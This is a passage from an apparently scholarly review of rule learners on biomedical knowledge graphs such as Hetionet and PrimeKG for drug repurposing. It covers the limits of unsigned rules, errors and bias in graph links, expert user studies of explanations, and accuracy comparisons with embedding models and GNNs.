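Paths should be more likely to be mechanistic for diseases that have no approved drug. Six of the eight associative patterns in the table require an approved drug, so without one a model has to rely more on genes. But its predictions may also be less accurate, because it can't use four of the five patterns with the largest advantage over the shuffled networks.

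## What can a rule over a biomedical graph not say?

Even a mechanistic rule omits much of what pharmacologists mean by a mechanism. The binding rule requires that a drug binds a gene's protein and that the gene has some role in the disease, but not that the drug changes the protein's activity in a helpful direction. Some omissions come from the rule language, the set of statements a rule learner can produce. Others come from the graph and also affect embedding models and GNNs, which train on the same facts.

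### Two drugs, one receptor

In schizophrenia, excess dopamine signalling through the receptor DRD2 contributes to hallucinations and delusions. The antipsychotic haloperidol blocks DRD2. The Parkinson's drug cabergoline activates it, so one would expect it to make a psychosis worse. A graph with only general relations would hold these facts:

- binds(haloperidol, DRD2)
- binds(cabergoline, DRD2)
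- associated(DRD2, schizophrenia)

Both drugs meet the conditions of the rule treats(X,Y) if binds(X,G) and associated(G,Y), so the rule predicts with the same confidence that each treats schizophrenia. The explanation for cabergoline would be faithful to the model and every link in it would be true, but the drug would probably do harm.

Himmelstein and colleagues checked their top 100 predicted compounds for epilepsy against the medical literature and found that 77 suppress seizures, 15 cause them and eight have no established effect. They expect some high-scoring drugs to worsen the disease, because relations such as "binds" don't distinguish drugs that activate a protein from drugs that block it.

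An embedding model or GNN given only the three facts above would have no basis for separating the drugs either. Real graphs contain other links that can help. Hetionet, for instance, groups drugs into pharmacologic classes, some based on mechanism of action. A rule learner could use haloperidol's class to raise its score for schizophrenia, but it couldn't use cabergoline's class to lower that drug's score, because ordinary rules only add support. A GNN with negative weights could do this, so this limit comes from the rule language.

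### What signs repair

Signed relations record the direction of an effect. With them, the binding rule splits into two rules:

- treats(X,Y) if inhibits(X,G) and overactive_in(G,Y)
- treats(X,Y) if activates(X,G) and underactive_in(G,Y)

Haloperidol satisfies the rule about inhibition, and cabergoline satisfies neither rule. For longer chains, one can multiply the signs of the links, using +1 for activation and −1 for inhibition. If a drug inhibits protein A, A activates B, and B promotes the disease, the product is (−1) × (+1) × (+1) = −1, so the drug should counteract the disease.

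Half of all sign combinations have a product of −1, so one unsigned rule with three links becomes four signed rules, and one with seven links becomes 64. Each signed rule is as easy to read as the original, but there are fewer known treatments for estimating its confidence.

*Causal reasoning over knowledge graphs leveraging drug-perturbed and disease-specific transcriptomic signatures* (Domingo-Fernández, Gadiya and colleagues, 2022) tests signed paths of up to seven links with RPath, a program that checks each path against gene activity data. The drug should change the activity of each gene on the path in the direction the signs predict, and the disease should change it in the opposite direction.

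In the best of eight analyses, four of the five drug-disease pairs RPath selected (80%) had been in clinical trials, compared with 17% expected by chance. The eight analyses together made only 30 selections, 17 of which had been in trials. RPath needs activity data for both the drug and the disease, as well as information on how the drug affects its target. It also allows one mismatch or missing value per path, because most analyses would otherwise have selected nothing. Domingo-Fernández and colleagues counted a trial as a success whether or not the drug worked, so the test doesn't directly show that signs exclude harmful drugs.

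The signs can also be wrong. Hetionet takes its "compound upregulates gene" links from LINCS L1000, a large set of laboratory experiments. Himmelstein and colleagues checked LINCS L1000 experiments that forced cells to overproduce a gene's product, and in 36% of them that gene's measured activity went down. Overproducing a gene's product and suppressing the gene also had positively correlated effects on other genes 65% of the time, which suggests a general stress response. These problems may help explain why signed patterns predicted treatments only slightly better in the real Hetionet than in shuffled networks.

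Another difficulty is that a protein can become more active without any change in its gene's activity. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* describes methods that account for this by treating gene activity as a consequence of earlier signalling. They search upstream through a signed network for the proteins that best explain the measured changes.

Correct signs still don't guarantee that a gene is the right target. Dravet syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy, typically results from a mutation in SCN1A, a sodium channel gene. *A systems medicine strategy to predict the efficacy of drugs* (Taweel, Marson and Mirza, 2022) points out that some antiseizure drugs that affect SCN1A worsen the seizures, while some effective drugs don't affect it. A rule that uses signs could exclude drugs that block the channel, since the mutation usually leaves too little of it working, but it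 would not find the effective drugs that act elsewhere.

Hazra and Anandaram (2026) add in *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* that a credible candidate must reach its target at an achievable dose and in the relevant disease context. The nausea drug domperidone, for example, blocks DRD2, so it satisfies the signed rule for schizophrenia, but it barely enters the brain and doesn't work as an antipsychotic.

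### Richer rules and what they cost

Most rule learners use chains of two to four relations. To exclude domperidone, a rule needs a branching body, such as

treats(X,Y) if inhibits(X,G) and overactive_in(G,Y) and reaches(X,A) and located_in(Y,A)

Here A is a part of the body. A pharmacologist can read this rule easily, but it has two separate routes from X to Y, so no single chain can express it. AMIE allows rules with more than one route, but this rule has five atoms and AMIE's default limit is three. The graph is also a limit, because Hetionet has no relation for where a drug goes in the body.

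Longer rules take much more time to find. Ławrynowicz and colleagues report on RuDiK, a rule learner that uses paths of up to three links. With a limit of two links, the precision of its rules for predicting new facts fell to 49%. With a limit of four, RuDiK did not finish within 24 hours, and precision was not notably better.

Checking a branching condition that someone has already written is much easier than having a program search through all the alternatives to find one. Himmelstein and colleagues wrote a query that connects multiple sclerosis to biological processes through interacting genes, but only if those genes are more active in an affected tissue. Their simpler example queries each ran in under a second. An expert who knows which condition matters can therefore add it by hand.

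A rule can express dose or binding strength only if the graph stores the numbers and the rule learner can compare them. Hetionet includes every binding with a strength of at least 1 micromolar from one of its source databases, so a drug that binds a protein a thousand times more tightly gets the same link as one that barely qualifies. Neural-Num-LP, an extension of Neural LP, can learn numerical comparisons, such as "binds more strongly than 100 nanomolar". This condition is easy to read, but every distinct value in the data is a possible threshold.

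Neural-Num-LP can also learn negation, which would allow a rule to end with "and X is not contraindicated for Y". PrimeKG has the contraindication links that such a rule needs. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) counts 595 drugs in PrimeKG with at least three indications and three contraindications each. Hetionet has no contraindication links, so every drug would meet the condition. Even in PrimeKG, a drug could meet it only because a contraindication hasn't been recorded.

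A contraindication may also depend on dose or severity. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined 28,582 intensive-care stays. In 29.9% of them, the patient received a drug that PrimeKG lists as contraindicated for an organ problem that laboratory values showed but the coded diagnoses omitted. Some of these cases may be oversights. In others, doctors may have lowered the dose or judged the alternatives to be worse, and a bare link cannot express either condition.

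Rules can become more specific by naming entities or by using types from an ontology, a formal hierarchy of terms. AMIE leaves named entities out by default, while AnyBURL includes them and can produce millions of rules. A type condition such as "Y is an autoimmune disease" is readable, but the learner has to consider every level of the hierarchy. Types are useful only if the graph keeps the relevant distinctions. None of Hetionet's 137 diseases is a subtype of another, and its developers merged data on primary progressive multiple sclerosis into multiple sclerosis. Epilepsy is a single disease in Hetionet, so no rule learned from it can express that a drug helps most people with epilepsy but harms those with Dravet syndrome.

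### Missing and false links

A graph can also lack facts that doctors have known for decades. US regulators approved bupropion for smoking cessation in 1997, but Hetionet does not list it as a treatment for nicotine dependence. Any rule that correctly predicts this use therefore gets a lower confidence score.

Experts disagree about what belongs in the graph. Two physicians classified 1,388 candidate treatments for Hetionet as changing the disease, relieving symptoms or neither, and disagreed on 444 (32%). Himmelstein and colleagues then used a third physician's decisions. Different decisions could change the confidence of every rule for "treats".

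Automatically extracting facts from text adds errors. *SemaTyP*, a drug discovery method, uses facts that the program SemRep extracted from PubMed abstracts. More recent graphs use language models to extract facts. *ChronoMedKG* (2026) adds times to facts about diseases and keeps only facts on which at least two models agree. *MEDAKA* (2025) extracts facts from drug leaflets, whose wording is more regular than that of research papers. The last column of the table assumes that errors in different links are independent.

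| Facts | Check | Share correct | Chance that three links are all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemRep, as *SemaTyP* cites it | Published precision | 73% | 39% |
| *ChronoMedKG* | Comparison with Orphadata, a rare disease database | 92.7% | 80% |
| *MEDAKA* | Human review of 3,549 facts | 96.6% | 90% |

SemRep also found only 55% of the facts it should have found. *SemaTyP* discarded every fact that SemRep had extracted only once, which should remove many errors but also some true facts that few papers mention.

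Graphs built from databases are harder to check, because a true link may not appear in any paper. Vittor, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying biomedical knowledge in a modern multimodal graph*, had an AI agent search the literature for evidence on links in their graph, OptimusKG. It found support for 70.0% of the sampled links. The other 30% may still be true, since many came from large experiments whose results researchers may not have discussed individually. The agent also found support for 16.6% of deliberately false links.

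OptimusKG allows only one link between any two entities. If its sources disagree about the relation, a fixed priority order determines which relation becomes the link, and the graph stores the others as additional data. A rule learner that uses only the links would miss the disagreement.

When a false link satisfies a rule's body, the displayed rule and path still describe the calculation correctly, but the argument has a false premise. An embedding model can learn from the same false link, but readers can't find a premise to check in its score.

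### Well-studied genes have more links

Researchers study some genes and drugs far more than others. Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues (2024), in *The probability of edge existence due to node degree*, measured how well the number of links alone predicts which entities are connected. For a drug with u links and a gene with v links, in a network of m links, they approximate the probability of a link as

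uv / √((uv)² + (m − u − v + 1)²)

Hetionet has 11,571 binding links. The formula would give a drug with 50 of them and a gene with 100 a 0.40 probability of being linked. For a drug with five and a gene with ten, the probability would be 0.004. The formula uses no information about chemistry or biology.

Zietz and colleagues used each node's link count to reconstruct 20 of Hetionet's networks, each containing one type of relation. They measured the AUROC, which is the chance that a method ranks a real link above a pair with no link, so guessing scores 0.5. The AUROC was at least 0.95 for 17 of the networks. It fell to about 0.5 when they used link counts from a protein network based partly on the literature to predict a network from systematic experiments, which are less influenced by what researchers already find interesting.

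A protein's number of links in the literature-based network seems to depend largely on how much researchers have studied it. A drug that binds a little-studied gene may satisfy no rule, even if the gene is important in the disease. This bias can also affect black-box models, and link counts largely explained the predictions of the path-walking agents on MoA-net.

### Why high confidence is not evidence of causation

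A rule's confidence reflects how often its body and head occur together, not whether changing one would cause a change in the other. Himmelstein and colleagues predicted epilepsy treatments partly from side effects, such as double vision, that candidates share with known epilepsy drugs. Altering a drug so that it also caused double vision could raise its score, but that would be no reason to expect fewer seizures.

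Some links record only co-occurrence. Hetionet's "disease resembles disease" links connect diseases that appear together in MEDLINE articles more often than chance would predict. The graph has only 543 of them, yet the pattern "treats a similar disease" had the fifth-largest weight in the final model. The links between diseases and symptoms, and between diseases and parts of the body, come from the same kind of count.

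Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Edge, Doubt the Arrow*, tested whether co-occurrence can support causal claims. A language model extracted cause-and-effect pairs from 328,839 hospital discharge summaries. For each pair, they calculated the lift, P(B given A) / P(B), which shows how much more common condition B is among patients with condition A than among patients overall. Alcoholic cirrhosis and hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure, had a lift of 65. Lift is the same in both directions, so it can't show which condition causes the other.

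The confidence of the rule "B if A" is P(B given A). The reverse rule, "A if B", can have a different confidence, but the difference depends on how common each condition is. Suppose 1,000 patients have cirrhosis, 200 have encephalopathy and 180 have both. The rule "encephalopathy if cirrhosis" has a confidence of 180/1,000 = 0.18, while "cirrhosis if encephalopathy" has a confidence of 180/200 = 0.90. Cirrhosis is the cause here, so the rule with the higher confidence runs from the effect to the cause.

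Lan and colleagues also tried to determine direction from the order in which hospitals recorded the diagnoses. When the order indicated a direction, it matched the one in SemMedDB, a database of facts that SemRep extracted from the literature, in only 54.2% of 686 cases. The direction that the language model derived from the notes matched SemMedDB in 73.6% of 4,943 cases. SemMedDB contains errors too, and it covered only 30.4% of the candidate relations.

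In a drug graph, a known treatment can produce the evidence that seems to predict it. Once a drug is known to work for a disease, researchers may study the genes it binds in patients with that disease. Text mining can then turn their papers into "associated" links, and Hetionet takes some of these links from text mining. Such links would raise the binding rule's confidence, even though they exist only because the treatment was already known.

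### Do readers catch the errors?

Visible rules let readers look for false links and missing signs. There is some evidence that readers find false links, such as simvastatin's three false targets in the AstraZeneca study. Once someone deletes such a link, AnyBURL will stop using it in paths the next time it makes predictions, while an embedding model would need retraining.

Readers can check a link more easily if the graph records its source. Hetionet's binding links refer to 10,646 publications, but Vittor and colleagues note that most biomedical graphs include no such information. *From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility* (Bertl and Sinno, 2026) argues that every link in an explanation should come with its source and a measure of uncertainty, because a plausible explanation can rest on weak evidence.

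A missing sign is harder to notice because nothing in the explanation looks wrong unless the reader already knows that cabergoline activates DRD2. Himmelstein and colleagues identified the 15 seizure-causing drugs by looking up all 100 compounds, and only then used the graph to investigate them. Nine of the 15 had a similar three-ring structure, and the drugs' targets suggested that blocking acetylcholine receptors might be the cause.

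Programs can also use rules to search for errors. RuDiK learns negative rules, such as a rule that someone born outside the United States cannot be its president, and flags facts that violate them. Ławrynowicz and colleagues report that these detections are 97% accurate. RuDiK flagged between 0.23% and 0.6% of the facts in three general graphs. In medicine, a negative rule could flag a treatment link for a drug that activates an overactive protein, but only if the graph records both directions of effect.

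Language models now use graph facts too, and they may rely on those facts even when they are wrong. Du and colleagues gave a language model patient records and facts from PrimeKG, and had it rank five candidate answers. It ranked the correct answer first in 57.5% of cases. When they deleted the decisive fact, or replaced or shuffled the facts, this fell to between 18.5% and 29.9%, compared with 20% for random guessing. These results were no better than the model's result without graph facts, and some were worse. A reader who recognized the altered facts as wrong could have ignored them and done no worse than without the graph facts.

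The simvastatin case shows that experts can catch a false link, but not how many they miss. Researchers could measure this by inserting false links and reversed effects into displayed paths and counting how many the experts report.

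## Do explanations help biomedical experts decide?

Experts spotted simvastatin's false targets by reading a walk through the knowledge graph, but this one case doesn't show that explanations generally lead to better decisions. Testing this requires an experiment in which people judge predictions with and without explanations. TxGNN's developers ran one, although TxGNN is not a rule learner.

### TxGNN's pilot study

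Huang and colleagues recruited 12 experts: five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists. Each expert judged 16 predicted treatments, 12 correct and four wrong. For each one, the expert decided whether the drug could treat the disease and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, while the software recorded how long they took. In the comparison the paper reports, the experts saw either TxGNN's score alone or the score with paths from the explainer.

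With paths, the experts' accuracy rose from 54.2% to 79.2%, a relative increase of 46% (P = 0.0443), and their average confidence rose from 2.38 to 3.54, a relative increase of 49% (P = 0.0041). They also took about three times as long, 58 seconds per prediction instead of 18.

In the questionnaire afterwards, 11 of the 12 participants agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable, and eight said they would not rely on the predictions without explanations. These answers are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures because some participants may have wanted to be polite. The team had recruited them through personal contacts and through mailing lists and Slack channels at collaborating institutions, and an interviewer watched each participant's screen over Zoom.

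### Four displays, one explainer

The pilot appears to be the same experiment that Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI*, had published two years earlier. The participants match down to their average age of 34.25, and the results agree to three decimal places. The earlier paper introduces DrugExplorer, an interface for examining a GNN's drug predictions, and it describes four conditions instead of two:

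- the score alone
- the score with lists of important entities around the drug and around the disease
- the score with a network diagram of the most important links
- the score with separate paths from the drug to the disease

Each expert judged four predictions in each condition, which gives 48 judgements per condition.

| What the expert saw | Right judgements | Share | Confidence (1–5) | Seconds per prediction |
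|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 26 of 48 | 54.2% | 2.38 | 18 |
| Lists of entities | 26 of 48 | 54.2% | 2.69 | about 92 |
| Network diagram | 32 of 48 | 66.7% | 3.17 | about 92 |
| Paths | 38 of 48 | 79.2% | 3.54 | 58 |

The comparison between paths and scores therefore uses 96 judgements, although Huang and colleagues say their results draw on all 192. On average, an expert got 3.2 of four predictions right with paths and 2.2 with scores alone, so the 46% improvement is one more right answer per expert.

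Wang and colleagues found that only the paths led to significantly higher accuracy than the score alone. The longer thinking time can't explain this gain by itself, because the experts spent five times as long with the lists of entities as with the score alone and were no more accurate. The researchers used the same explainer, GraphMask, for all three displays, so the differences come from how they presented its output.

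In interviews, all the participants said they mainly looked for connections between the drug and the disease. The lists don't show any, which may be why they failed. Two people searched for entities that appeared in both lists, which one called "extremely painful". Others used their medical knowledge to fill in a connection.

The way explanations are presented complicates any comparison between rule learners and black-box models. If one model's explanations appear as paths and another's as a network diagram, a difference in the experts' accuracy might be due entirely to the format.

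### Did the experts get better at rejecting wrong predictions?

Someone who accepted all 16 predictions without reading anything would score 75%. The experts did much worse than this with scores alone and only slightly better with paths.

If each condition contained the usual mix of predictions, 36 of its 48 judgements would concern correct predictions and 12 would concern wrong ones. An expert who accepted 58% of the predictions at random would accept 21 correct ones and reject 5 wrong ones, for a total of 26 right judgements, the same as the actual result for scores alone. If showing paths only made experts accept every prediction, the total would rise to 36, but the observed total was 38. In principle, greater trust could therefore account for ten of the 12 additional right judgements, and chance could easily account for the other two.

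It is also possible that paths made the experts more discerning. Here are two invented breakdowns that both add up to 38:

| | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trusting experts | 36 of 36 | 2 of 12 | 38 |
| More discerning experts | 28 of 36 | 10 of 12 | 38 |

The difference would matter a lot in practice, because most candidates on a real list probably don't work. If ten out of 100 candidates worked, then at the rates in the table, the trusting experts would accept all ten but also 75 drugs that don't work. The discerning experts would accept about eight of the ten and only 15 that don't work.

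Neither article's main text gives separate accuracy figures for the four wrong predictions. Huang and colleagues report that explanations raised the experts' confidence in correct predictions, but a more trusting group would show the same effect. They also conclude that paths helped experts "identify failure points". One could check this by comparing how often the experts rejected the wrong predictions with and without paths.

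Wang and colleagues report seeing no blind trust. Every participant said they consulted their own knowledge first, and nine of the 12 said they examined the explanation even when that knowledge was enough to decide. These answers make it less likely that the experts accepted everything, though people don't always describe their own decisions accurately.

Even separate figures would be weak evidence. The study included only four wrong predictions, and about three experts would have judged each of them with paths. One wrong prediction that was unusually easy to spot could change the result considerably.

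### How the experts read the paths

When participants didn't know the drug or the disease, they judged whether the path made biological sense. Five of them considered a direct path from drug to protein to disease strong evidence. One described a path through two proteins in the same part of the body as "more like a correlation rather than a causation". The experts were therefore judging general patterns, much as they would judge a rule.

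Experts could also mistake an explanation of the model's prediction for a description of the biology. DrugExplorer draws thicker lines for links that matter more to the GNN's prediction. Three participants found the differences between the explanations and real mechanisms confusing, and Wang and colleagues note that users can easily mistake a thick line for a strong biological effect. Users may similarly mistake a rule's high confidence for evidence of a strong drug effect.

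Five participants wanted more detail about the entities and links. For example, one wanted to know how a protein takes part in a pathway before treating the path as strong evidence. An ordinary rule with the same relations would also leave out this information.

The stakes may also be higher than in laboratory screening. One pain specialist, who often prescribes drugs for unapproved uses, described how they would act on a promising prediction. They would check the mechanism and possible harms, try the drug on patients who had not responded to standard treatment, and then run clinical trials if it seemed to work. Patients would receive the drug before any trial, so a convincing path to a wrong prediction could harm them.

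### Studies that asked for opinions

*Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2024) lists only two papers on helping people understand explanations of GNNs. One is the DrugExplorer study, and the other concerns product recommendations. Several later studies of drug discovery tools collected experts' opinions but did not measure their decisions.

People's opinions of an explanation can change once they have to use it. During the tutorial for DrugExplorer, one participant called the network diagram "so much better than others". After judging the 16 predictions, the same person preferred the paths and said the diagram was only more attractive. Two other participants also changed their views.

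In *molIEreVIS*, Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) tested an interface with three experts from the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim. The interface displays the results of a company program that looks for other diseases that a known drug mechanism might treat. The program scores each disease by a weighted sum of evidence from genetics, gene activity, proteins and publications. Users can see how each piece of evidence contributes to the score, then look up paths in PrimeKG as a separate check.

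In 70-minute sessions, the experts completed short exercises and explored the interface freely while thinking aloud. They spent most of their free exploration on the underlying evidence and especially liked the publication abstracts with highlighted passages. Two of the three thought the PrimeKG stage had too much information, though one of them found a path there that she said she would "definitely have missed".

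Some of the experts' reactions suggest that they were testing the program against what they already believed. One found a mechanism's established use near the top of the list and said "That's a good sign!". Another looked up a disease, found that it had a low rank and long, mostly negative paths, and was "not surprised". Checking familiar cases is a sensible way to learn a tool, but it doesn't show whether experts would accept a good candidate that contradicted their expectations.

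Because the interface shows the real calculation, Alnouri and colleagues could also trace a distortion in one score to its source. In the score for psoriasis and a mechanism that blocks the receptor IL1RL2, the small amount of opposing evidence in the gene activity data almost cancelled out the supporting evidence. The distortion came from the step that puts different kinds of evidence on a common scale. A path through PrimeKG would not have revealed it, because PrimeKG is not used to calculate the score.

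*HypoChainer* (2025) presents a system in which experts question a language model about a GNN's predictions. The language model answers using connections in a knowledge graph, and the experts and the model build a chain of reasoning together. The system then filters the predictions by how well the graph supports them. Its developers, whose collaborators included two researchers at an immunochemistry institute, evaluated it with a case study and expert interviews. The answers may help experts form hypotheses, but a chain built from the graph need not match how the GNN reached its prediction.

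Two other projects changed the content or structure of explanations without making them noticeably clearer to people. In *Explainable Drug Repurposing in Context via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Stork and colleagues (2023) rewarded a path-walking agent for paths that fit the context of the drug and disease. The paths became more coherent by the team's own measure, but domain experts found them about as interpretable as before. In a student thesis, Zwart reorganized the knowledge graph behind a drug repurposing system and compared the explanations using questionnaires, which showed no significant change in explainability. Zwart concluded that presentation also needs attention.

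### Ratings of agents with and without rules

In *Agentic Personas for Adaptive Scientific Explanations with Knowledge Graphs* (Nunes, Guerreiro and Pesquita, 2026), 11 experts rated explanations from MINERVA, PoLo and REx on Hetionet. Of these, only PoLo gets a bonus for following logical rules. The experts also rated RExLight, a version of REx without background terms from medical vocabularies. The table shows average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, for ten drug repurposing predictions.

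| Agent | Valid | Relevant | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| PoLo | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| RExLight | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| REx | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

PoLo's rule bonus gave it no advantage. The results for predicted drug targets were similar: MINERVA and PoLo both scored 2.6 for validity, and REx scored 3.5. However, PoLo is a poor test of rules because it mostly followed a side-effect pattern that it would have learned without the bonus. Many experts in this study distrusted arguments based on shared side effects.

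RExLight, which uses no background terms, still scored well above MINERVA, so these terms explain only part of raters' preference for REx. Combining several paths in one explanation could account for some of the rest.

Only four of the 11 experts had a background purely in the life sciences. Five had a computer science background and biomedical experience, and two worked in computational biology. Individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of about 1 point.

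### Explanations for different kinds of expert

Nunes and colleagues used the experts' comments to train agents for different tastes. They grouped 15 sets of comments into two clusters and had a language model write a fictional character for each. "Elena", who represents 13 of the sets, wants firm evidence of a mechanism and accepts extra detail only when it supports that mechanism. "Leo", who represents the other two, wants a short explanation with a few clear connections.

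A second language model then played each character and rated the agent's paths during training. The agent received the character's rating as a reward only if the path reached the right disease and was specific enough. Nunes and colleagues estimate that human experts would have needed about 250 hours to give this feedback, compared with 1.3 hours for the language model.

To test the result, the researchers used three questions about preferences to assign 22 new participants to Elena or Leo. Each participant compared ten explanations from the matching agent with ten from the standard REx. Elena's group preferred the agent's explanations in 76% of cases and Leo's group in 63%. Average validity ratings were 3.81 for Elena's agent, 4.06 for Leo's and 3.50 for REx.

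These results don't establish that matching explanations to people helped. Neither Elena's group nor Leo's saw the other's explanations, so both agents might produce explanations that most people like better. A language model also wrote a text to accompany each explanation, and for the adapted versions it took the character's preferences into account, so participants may have been responding to the wording rather than the paths. In Leo's group, agreement between raters was close to zero or negative on all three scales, which suggests that its members did not share the same preferences.

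Training on approval also risks making wrong predictions more convincing, because it makes the paths behind them more plausible to a certain kind of reader. Researchers could test this by asking each group to judge a mix of right and wrong predictions.

### How to compare learned rules with post hoc paths

None of these experiments had experts make decisions using rules from a rule learner such as AnyBURL. DrugExplorer can group paths by metapath, which comes close to showing the bodies of rules. But Wang and colleagues demonstrated this feature only in the interviews. They left it out of the accuracy test because the other displays could not group explanations, so the test doesn't show whether a general pattern helps more than a single path.

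A fair comparison would use the same drug-disease pairs and the same visual design for every group of experts. One group could see only the prediction score, another could also see a path from a post hoc explainer, and a third could see the score with a learned rule, its confidence and one grounding. Half the predictions should be wrong, and the researchers should report how often each group accepted right and wrong predictions.

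Another group should see a path chosen at random from all the short paths between the drug and the disease. A path can contain facts the experts don't know, such as which protein a drug binds. In TxGNN's pilot, people who saw only a score did not get these facts, so part of the benefit could have come from the facts themselves. If random paths helped as much as the model's explanations, the experts would be benefiting from the information in the knowledge graph and not from an explanation of the model.

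### Are shorter rules more convincing?

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-Based Models*, collected about 3,000 judgements of rules from online workers. They found no strong preference for simple rules, although developers often assume that people prefer them. In some domains, the workers weakly preferred longer rules.

They relate this to known biases such as the conjunction fallacy. In the classic example, people read about a socially committed woman named Linda and judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The added detail fits the description and makes the story more believable.

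A similar effect could occur with drugs. Suppose the binding rule has a confidence of 0.25, and adding the condition that the gene is active in the affected tissue leaves the confidence unchanged. A pharmacologist might find the longer rule more convincing even though it is right no more often. AMIE would discard the longer rule because the added condition doesn't raise its confidence. A path from a post hoc explainer has no confidence figure that the reader could use to check a plausible explanation.

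The study used everyday subjects and online workers, so the preference might differ among pharmacologists. Scientists at Healx did find a longer rule more useful than a shorter one with higher confidence, but the longer rule also contained more biology. Even a rule short enough to read easily can be too convincing.

### Putting rules into sentences

Shirvani-Mahdavi, Wingfield and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rule2Text* that rules are often hard to understand, especially for non-experts, because their structure is abstract and their relations have cryptic names. They therefore had language models turn AMIE's rules into ordinary sentences. Their graphs came from Freebase, a database of general knowledge.

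Three annotators who knew logical notation rated the correctness of the sentences from 1 to 5, based on whether each contained every part of the rule in the right logical order. On 100 rules, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 3.94 with a basic prompt, 4.21 when the prompt also named the type of each variable, such as "sports event", and 4.28 with a prompt that led it through the rule step by step. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, at 4.67. It scored 4.80 on rules with one condition and 4.61 on rules with two, the most that AMIE's settings allowed.

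The sentences sometimes included entities that were not in the rule. With the basic prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo invented about one entity for every five sentences, and about one for every three when the relation's name combined two others. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues trace most of the inventions to such complicated names. They considered the numbers negligible and did not count inventions when they compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with the newer models. In a medical rule, however, a single invented protein could change the reason completely.

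Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li (*Rule2Text*, 2025) extended the work to graphs that don't specify entity types. They had the language model infer the types from three random examples of each rule. For a rule about competitors in sports tournaments, all three examples involved tennis, so the model labeled the entities as tennis players, although the rule covered professional athletes in general. Similarly, the model could describe a rule about all drugs that bind a certain gene as a rule about blood pressure drugs.

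A sentence that explains a rule can also leave out the rule's uncertainty. Gemini turned one rule into "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range", although AMIE's settings allowed rules with a confidence as low as 0.1. In the same style, the binding rule would become "Drugs that bind a gene associated with a disease treat that disease". This sentence would get the top score for correctness because it contains every part of the rule, but it omits the rule's confidence of 0.25.

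Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li also used a biomedical graph, ogbl-biokg, which has about 5.1 million facts about drugs, diseases, proteins, side effects and protein functions. AMIE found 145,114 rules in it. The graph identifies entities by codes such as "drug_742", so a pharmacologist couldn't tell which drug a sentence was about until someone looked up the code.

For this graph, they report how closely sentences from a smaller model, Zephyr, resembled reference sentences, but they report no human ratings of correctness. They built the references from Gemini's sentences, and either people or Gemini itself checked the quality. After training on such sentences, Zephyr's score on METEOR, a similarity measure that accounts for synonyms and word order, rose from 0.36 to 0.81. High similarity does not guarantee the right meaning, because a sentence with "activates" in place of "inhibits" would share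 nearly every word with the reference but give the pharmacologist the opposite reason.

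## Do rule learners give up accuracy on biomedical graphs?

Rule learners do at least as well as embedding models and GNNs at predicting treatments on Hetionet, which provides the clearest evidence. In these tests, researchers hide some of the graph's 755 known treatments and have each model rank diseases for a drug. Results on other graphs are more mixed, and the best-known test on diseases without any treatment did not include rule learners.

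### Two rankings on Hetionet

In the paper that introduced PoLo, Liu and colleagues split Hetionet's treatments at random into 483 for training, 121 for tuning and 151 for testing. *Explainable drug repurposing via path based knowledge graph completion* (Jiménez, Merino and colleagues, 2024) introduced XG4Repo, a rule learner for drug repurposing, and used another random split, with 598 for training, 75 for tuning and 82 for testing. The table shows the MRR in each study. Ranking the 137 diseases at random would give an MRR of about 0.04.

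| Model | Kind | Liu and colleagues | Jiménez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| XG4Repo | Rule learner | – | 0.612 |
| SAFRAN | Rule learner | – | 0.563 |
| AnyBURL | Rule learner | 0.322 | 0.520 |
| PoLo | Path-walking agent | 0.402 | – |
| MINERVA | Path-walking agent | 0.370 | 0.359 |
| CompGCN | GNN | 0.292 | – |
| R-GCN | GNN | 0.135 | – |
| DistMult | Embedding model | 0.287 | – |
| ComplEx | Embedding model | 0.250 | – |
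| TransE | Embedding model | 0.205 | – |

In the older ranking, AnyBURL beat every embedding model and GNN. Its lead of 0.03 over CompGCN is about the size of the sampling error expected with 151 test facts, so it is safer to say that AnyBURL matched the best black-box model. The two agents beat AnyBURL in that ranking, but this result was not repeated in the newer one, where AnyBURL is far ahead of MINERVA.

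Liu and colleagues were surprised to find no trade-off between explainability and accuracy. They suggest that embedding models do badly because they learn from one link at a time, while the patterns that predict treatments mostly span two or more links. GNNs can learn from these longer patterns, but genes in Hetionet have about 123 links each, and averaging over that many neighbours may blur the signal. This may explain part of the result, but CompGCN came close to AnyBURL despite the dense graph.

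The differences among the rule learners in the newer ranking are also uncertain. XG4Repo put the right disease first for 40 of the 82 test facts, SAFRAN for 36, AnyBURL for 32 and MINERVA for 20. Jiménez and colleagues report that the rule learners' 90% confidence intervals overlap. They also list PoLo's published scores for comparison, but those come from the other split, which had fewer training treatments.

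### How XG4Repo works

XG4Repo builds on RNNLogic, which trains two parts together. A neural network, the generator, proposes rules, and a predictor uses them to rank diseases for the drugs in the training data. RNNLogic then scores each rule by how much it helped, and the generator learns to propose more rules like the best ones. Jiménez and colleagues started the generator with AnyBURL's rules, after removing those that were too specific. They trained it only on treatments, although the rules can use any relation in the graph. For the comparison, they took only 100 rules from the generator.

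The program writes out the rules in ordinary language, with a score for each rule's contribution to the prediction. It also produces database queries that retrieve the groundings.

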